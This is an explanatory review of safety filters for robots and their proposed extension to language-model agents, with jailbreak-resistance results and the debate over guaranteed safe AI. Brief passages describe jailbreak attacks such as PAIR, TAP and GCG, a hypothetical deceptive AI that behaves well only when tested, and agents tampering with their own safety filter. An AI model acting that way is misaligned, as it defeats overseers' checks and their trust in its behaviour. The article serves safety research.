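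The filter that relied on the learned value survived 44% of games against its own dedicated adversary. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the gameplay filter's strength forced its adversary to find better attacks. That adversary was indeed the most damaging for every controller they tested. It is also unclear how many games a perfect controller could have won. Still, the result shows that a high safe rate under random disturbances is a poor guide to the worst case. Nguyen and colleagues say the method should not be relied on alone in a system where failure would be catastrophic.

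Later work, without Hsu, has tried to make the adversary more dependable. MAGICS, a 2024 method by Wang, Hu, Nguyen and Fisac, addresses the lack of any proof that this kind of training converges. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that MAGICS training converges to a "local minimax equilibrium" when the adversary learns faster than the controller. At that equilibrium, no small change to the adversary makes it more effective against the current controller. A very different attack might still work better, so the result does not restore the robust guarantee.

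The 2026 paper itself, published in April, changes how the filter intervenes. Robust versions of the control barrier functions described earlier usually need explicit equations for both the robot and the disturbance. They also tend to protect only part of the safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that the exact safety value function V is itself a robust barrier function for the whole safe set. Their filter chooses the control u closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

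min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)).

Here Q is the smaller of the current margin g(x) and the value V of the next state. The designer chooses β, an increasing function that is zero at zero and never larger than its input. With β(V) = 0.9V, for example, V may fall by at most a tenth in one step. An acceptable control always exists, because the ideal fallback never lets V fall. Any acceptable control keeps V at zero or above, so the robot stays in the safe set. Once a computer has learned V and Q, the filter can apply this rule without equations of motion.

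For a complicated robot, finding the worst disturbance for every candidate control would take too long. Oh and colleagues instead use a learned adversary that is given the control before it responds and was trained against controllers saved from several training runs. The guarantee then covers only adversaries similar to the learned one.

Oh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Go2 with 36 state variables. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the new filter, 38% with a filter that switches to the fallback at the last moment, and 16% with no filter. The new filter also changed the task policy's actions much less. But the attacks came from the same learned adversary that the new filter uses, so they were attacks it was designed to anticipate. Oh and colleagues did not compare it with the gameplay filter or repeat the 2024 test, in which a new adversary trains against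 the finished filter. On an inverted pendulum, which has only two state variables, they did compute a worst disturbance for each filter, and theirs stayed safe in all 20 trials.

### Rooms the robot has never seen

A bound on forces does little to help a home robot that must navigate unfamiliar rooms with a camera. Few designers could write down a bound on how furniture may look or where people may put it. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) used a probabilistic guarantee for this problem in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*.

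Training has two stages before deployment. In the "Sim" stage, the robot learns a task policy and a fallback policy in simulated rooms with random furniture, where collisions do no harm. At first it mostly follows the fallback. The task policy gradually takes over, while the safety filter, or shield, becomes active more often. In the "Lab" stage, the rooms are more realistic and the shield is always on. It compares the learned safety value with a threshold and switches to the fallback when a collision seems likely.

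The fallback learns from the distance to the nearest obstacle, so it can learn from near misses. Two earlier methods learn only from whether a collision occurred. Hsu and colleagues report 4% to 77% fewer safety violations than with those methods in Lab training, depending on the type of room, and 26% to 54% fewer in later tests.

The guarantee comes from *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018), which treats rooms as statistical learning theory treats training examples. It applies to a probability distribution over policies. In the 2022 work, the task policy receives a random input that determines, for example, which way the robot goes round an obstacle. The Lab stage leaves the neural networks alone and adjusts only the distribution of this input. If N is the number of Lab rooms, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

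average score in new rooms ≥ average score in Lab rooms − √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

The score can be the rate of collision-free runs or the rate of runs that also reach the goal. KL measures how far Lab training has moved the distribution from where it started, so a policy that adapts heavily to the Lab rooms gets a weaker guarantee. Hsu and colleagues set δ to 0.01, so the formula subtracts about 20 percentage points for 100 rooms and 7 for 1,000 even if KL is zero. They calculated their final bounds with a slightly tighter version of the formula.

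The table gives results for the most realistic rooms, with 1,000 Lab rooms for each method. For the robot results, a four-legged robot made three attempts in each of ten real indoor locations.

| Measure | With shield | PAC-Bayes without shield | Filter trained on collisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safety | 70.8% | 30.4% | None |
| Safety in new simulated rooms | 79.4% | 36.7% | 71.3% |
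| Safety on the real robot | 86.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| Guaranteed success | 70.1% | 29.7% | None |
| Success in new simulated rooms | 78.6% | 36.6% | 71.2% |
| Success on the real robot | 76.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |

The shield more than doubled the guaranteed safety rate to 70.8%, which still allows a collision in almost three runs out of ten. Across the five types of simulated room, the best safety guarantees ranged from 63% to 92%. The shield could also be too cautious. In one cluttered real room, it kept steering the robot away from the centre, and all three attempts ran out of time. With a less cautious threshold, the robot reached its target.

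The real-world results agree with the guarantee, but it does not cover them because the theorem requires the Lab rooms and the real rooms to come from the same distribution. The Lab rooms were simulated, and Hsu and colleagues picked the ten real locations for their similarity to the simulated rooms. They acknowledge that a tight guarantee takes at least a few hundred Lab environments, which is more than a university group can easily build. They think companies with large test sites or vehicle fleets could run the Lab stage under real conditions.

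## How does this work bear on the wider debate about AI safety?

Hsu's papers are about machines that move. The argument that their methods also suit chatbots and software agents comes mostly from other researchers, especially Hsu's former adviser, Fisac, and Andrea Bajcsy, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) draws on Hsu's review and on ISAACS, but Hsu did not co-write it.

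### A chatbot as a control system

In one of their examples, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to put the kernels in a bowl, cover it with a plate and microwave it. No sentence in that exchange is harmful in itself, so a program that scans text for dangerous content would probably let it through. But if the child picks a metal bowl, following the advice may start a fire. As with the car coasting towards the wall, a safety filter would have to act before anything looks wrong. It would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

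Bajcsy and Fisac match each part of a safety filter to a counterpart in such a conversation. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built working versions of such a filter for language-model agents, including one that shops online within a budget. Bajcsy and Fisac supervised the work.

| Part of the filter | Robot | Chatbot (Bajcsy and Fisac) | Shopping agent (Pandya and colleagues) |
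|---|---|---|---|
| State | Positions, speeds, joint angles | The model's internal encoding of the conversation | An encoding of the web page's text |
| Control | Motor torque | The next word or sentence, or an online operation | A change to the cart |
| Disturbance | Wind, pushes, model error | What the user does next | No adversary |
| Failure set | Collisions, falls | Harm to a critical need, such as injury or financial ruin | Cart total above the budget |
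| Safety margin g | Distance to an obstacle | No general formula | Budget minus cart total |
| Fallback policy | Braking, or a learned controller | A policy trained only to avoid harm | A policy trained only to keep the cart within budget |

The failure set covers what Bajcsy and Fisac call needs, which a chatbot must never violate, as opposed to a user's values, which it may trade off against each other.

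Treating the user as the disturbance raises the same difficulty as total brake failure did for the car. If the user might do anything, no advice is safe, because a child can ignore the warning and use the metal bowl anyway. Designers therefore have to assume limits on the user's behaviour, for example that people do not knowingly harm themselves. These assumptions form the chatbot's operational design domain.

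With that bound, the filter theorem applies almost unchanged. However, it now guarantees only that the AI system never enters a state that it assesses as a possible failure. Bajcsy and Fisac define failure this way because a chatbot often cannot observe the harm it does, such as the effect of a racist remark on its reader. A chatbot that never detects such harm would satisfy the theorem. A car also depends on its sensors, but an engineer can check a distance sensor with a tape measure.

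### Guardrails that steer instead of refusing

Most existing guardrails for language models classify an output as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. Pandya and colleagues point out that refusal can be dangerous too, because an agent that stops steering a fast car near an obstacle causes a crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, therefore learns a fallback policy along with the monitor. They trained ReGuard, a small Llama model with about one billion parameters, using the avoid-only form of the safety equation.

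In the main test, an agent steers a simulated car past obstacles. It reads a text description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses to turn left, turn right or go straight. The table shows the results when each model drove by itself.

| Model in control | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
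| Llama trained on a judge model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The GPT models had instructions but no training for the task, and stronger models have since replaced them, so the gap may be smaller today. The comparison with the controller that knew the exact positions is less likely to become outdated, and it suggests that working from text lowered ReGuard's success rate by about eight percentage points.

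ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. When a proposed action would lead to a crash even if the fallback took over, the monitor flagged it only 56% of the time. Hsu and colleagues measured this kind of error, called false success, in 2021. It may occur partly because the avoid-only equation credits states where failure is already unavoidable with their current margin. In 2021, they addressed the problem by simulating the fallback before relying on it, which is harder for a software agent because its surroundings include websites and people.

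Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter for several Llama models and compared it with a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely used text classifier. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which a real car cannot do. It did not help the agents reach the goal more often. Adding a separately trained recovery policy barely improved the results, even though one such policy drove well by itself. The classifier had learned to recognise only actions that cause a crash at the next step, when it was too late for the recovery policy to prevent one, so a monitor has to detect danger while its fallback can still avert it.

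The shopping test was much easier. The agent could remove at most five items before checkout and had to bring the cart below $50. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any training, while the untrained Llama models succeeded from four or five. A few lines of ordinary code that removed the most expensive items would also work, so this test provides little evidence about harder financial harms.

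In a third setting, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Pandya and colleagues put the correct manoeuvre in ReGuard's prompt, so the test measured persuasion more than judgement. ReGuard's advice cut the driver's failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its recommendation in capitals, and the failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. This is harmless when a car is heading for an obstacle, but Bajcsy and Fisac warn that people could use the same kind of long-range planning to build systems that manipulate their users.

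### Training attackers and defenders together

ReGuard had no adversary in training, but other researchers do train language models against one. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, which resembles ISAACS more closely than ReGuard does. An attacker rewrites requests to get past a defender's safeguards, the defender answers, and a reward model scores the result. One side's gain is the other's loss, and both keep learning. The method reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95% in models that had already undergone safety training.

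Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that such strict opposition is a poor fit for safety training because the attacker's and defender's aims are not exact opposites. If the attacker wins whenever the defender fails, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about resisting real attacks. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. They also use separate models for the two roles, whereas Self-RedTeam uses one model for both.

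The table shows how often attacks succeeded against versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests. PAIR and TAP adapt readable prompts to the model under attack, while GCG uses the model's internals to search for strings that may not make sense to a human.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, prepared attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
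| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

Paulus and colleagues trained only against attacks in natural language, and GCG, which falls outside that range, still succeeded a quarter of the time. Similarly, the walking robot fell when someone pulled harder than the 50 N it had trained for. Because the boundary of "natural language" is vague, it is harder to tell when an attack falls outside the training range than when a pull exceeds 50 N, which a force gauge can measure.

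Continuing to train the attacker helped, but much more on one benchmark than the other. When the attacker was not trained further, prepared attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time instead of 8.5% on WildJailbreak, but only 5.1% instead of 4.7% on HarmBench. Training could also make the defender refuse more harmless requests. The Llama version complied with 69.9% of those in WildJailbreak, down from 98.8% before training, although it did slightly better than the original on a second test of harmless requests.

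This work differs from Hsu's in two ways. First, a language model judges the outcome, so the quality of the training depends on how accurate that judge is, whereas a simulator can measure whether a robot has fallen. Second, the training produces a better-behaved task policy with no separate filter. If a language model resists 95% of attacks, nothing stops the other 5% unless its developers add another safeguard.

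### When nobody can write down the failure

A safety filter's value function predicts a safety margin, so the filter needs a formula for that margin. A programmer can express a collision as a distance, but there is no comparable formula for deception or social harm.

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for the missing specification: rules set by society, common sense already present in AI models, direct feedback from users, and inferences from a user's behaviour. For common sense, they offer what they call anecdotal evidence from two exchanges with GPT-4, which recognised a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard and listed several dangers in the popcorn conversation.

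Robotics offers a more thorough test of learning a failure set from examples. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) taught a robot arm not to spill sweets from an open bag. They trained a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how that state will change after each action. People then labelled images by whether sweets had spilled, and a classifier trained on those labels supplied the margin g. They trained the fallback entirely on the world model's predictions. The training used the earlier safety equation without a disturbance, and the state, dynamics and margin were all learned. Where the world model predicted several possible next states, the equation took an average over them. It still separates failures from states that lead to them. In a simulated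 task where the arm had to lift a block from between two others, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the neighbouring blocks had fallen. V had already turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip.

On the real robot, a poorly trained task policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter still worked when the bag was a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the original ones, but the world model could not predict how they would move.

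The training data included 150 demonstrations in which the robot spilled the sweets, because a world model needs examples of failure to learn to predict it. Spilling sweets does little harm, so developers can let it happen to collect data. For rarer and more serious harms, they would need simulations, and would have to show that the simulated harm resembled the real one. Spills are also easy to label because they show up on camera and everyone agrees on what they are. Successful deception looks like honesty to the person labelling it, so the labels would tend to be wrong in the cases that matter most. Labellers may also disagree about what counts as social harm.

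### What a learned model does to the guarantee

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses one weakness of these filters, their reliance on average predictions. The method reintroduces an adversary, a learned disturbance that alters the world model's predictions in whatever way most endangers the robot, and trains the fallback against it, as ISAACS does with physical forces.

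The disturbance is hard to bound because it has no physical units. A change of 0.3 in one of a thousand latent numbers has no physical meaning, unlike a force of 50 N. Seo and Bajcsy limit how far the altered prediction may depart from the original, and penalise predictions that look unlike anything in the training data. They set both limits by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on held-out runs to choose a threshold that a new run of the same kind will stay within, with a stated probability.

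In a simulated block-pouring task, a policy without a filter succeeded in 44% of runs and failed in 54%. With Seo and Bajcsy's full method, it succeeded in 73% and failed in 19%. The restriction to familiar states was essential because without it, the adversary produced impossible accidents and the filter became so cautious that the robot never completed the task. On a real arm that had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, their filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% across three spatula surfaces with different friction.

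The conformal guarantee is narrower than these results might suggest, because it covers how often real motion will stay within the calibrated limits, not how often the egg will land safely. It also depends on the number of held-out runs. With the 50 used in the egg experiment, standard conformal prediction cannot support a level above 50/51, or about 98%. Seo and Bajcsy add that the guarantee is an average over conditions like those in the calibration data, and that it may weaken as the adversary pushes predictions away from those conditions. The adversary also cannot find an accident that the world model has never learned to represent.

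In the robust version of ISAACS, a failure within the period the proof covers means that some stated assumption was false, such as the bound on the disturbance. An engineer can look for the broken assumption and fix it. Bajcsy and Fisac call this kind of guarantee an "if–then" certificate, and they expect AI systems built on learned models to have only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. When the failure set is learned too, a filter can work as designed and still allow the harm. If a car's classifier was never trained on glass walls, V stays positive all the way to the glass, and adversarial training on the car's motion won't help. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal assurance, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine in ways that nobody has yet characterised.

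### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for advanced AI generally. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to supply three things: a world model of how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

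Hsu's filters are small examples of the same structure, although Dalrymple and colleagues address far more general systems. The robot's dynamics and disturbance bound serve as the world model, the failure set as the specification, and the forward-reachable sets in ISAACS as the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best argument is that relying on a test result means assuming that deployment will resemble the test. An attacker may find inputs that the testers missed, and a deceptive AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

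Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that with a world model, a specification and a verifier "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, called the talk one of the two most substantive critiques.

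The objection is much weaker for proofs about code than for proofs about the world. A programming language has exact rules, so a proof that a program never reads outside its allotted memory is about the program itself, provided the compiler and the chip work as specified. A proof that a car will not hit a wall is about equations that stand in for the car. An engineer could prove that the filter's code always brakes when the calculated stopping distance equals the distance to the wall. That proof would still be valid on the wet road, but the car would hit the wall because it needs more distance to stop than the filter calculated.

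But moving a problem can be worthwhile if it becomes easier to check. There is no direct test of whether a neural network is safe, but engineers can measure whether brakes deliver 5 m/s². The walking robot shows the benefit even without a strict proof, because its builders could trace the gameplay filter's failures to tugs above the stated bound.

For systems that deal mainly with people, the new problem may be no easier than the old one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make safety figures from earlier driving less reliable. They use this example as an objection to testing, but it applies equally to a world model that assumes drivers' behavior stays the same. A world model for a chatbot would have to cover what users might do after months of taking its advice.

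Software agents may also violate an assumption that robots usually satisfy. The filter theorem holds even for a hostile task policy, which makes it attractive to anyone worried about AI systems that pursue goals of their own, but it assumes that the policy can affect the world only through actions the filter checks. A walking robot's policy sends motor commands and cannot rewrite the filter, whereas an agent that can edit files and run programs might be able to. Bajcsy and Fisac are accordingly optimistic only on the condition that the filter is secure and unauthorised parties cannot remove or alter it. In control theory terms, the state would have to include the computer that runs the filter, and the failure set would have to include tampering with that computer.
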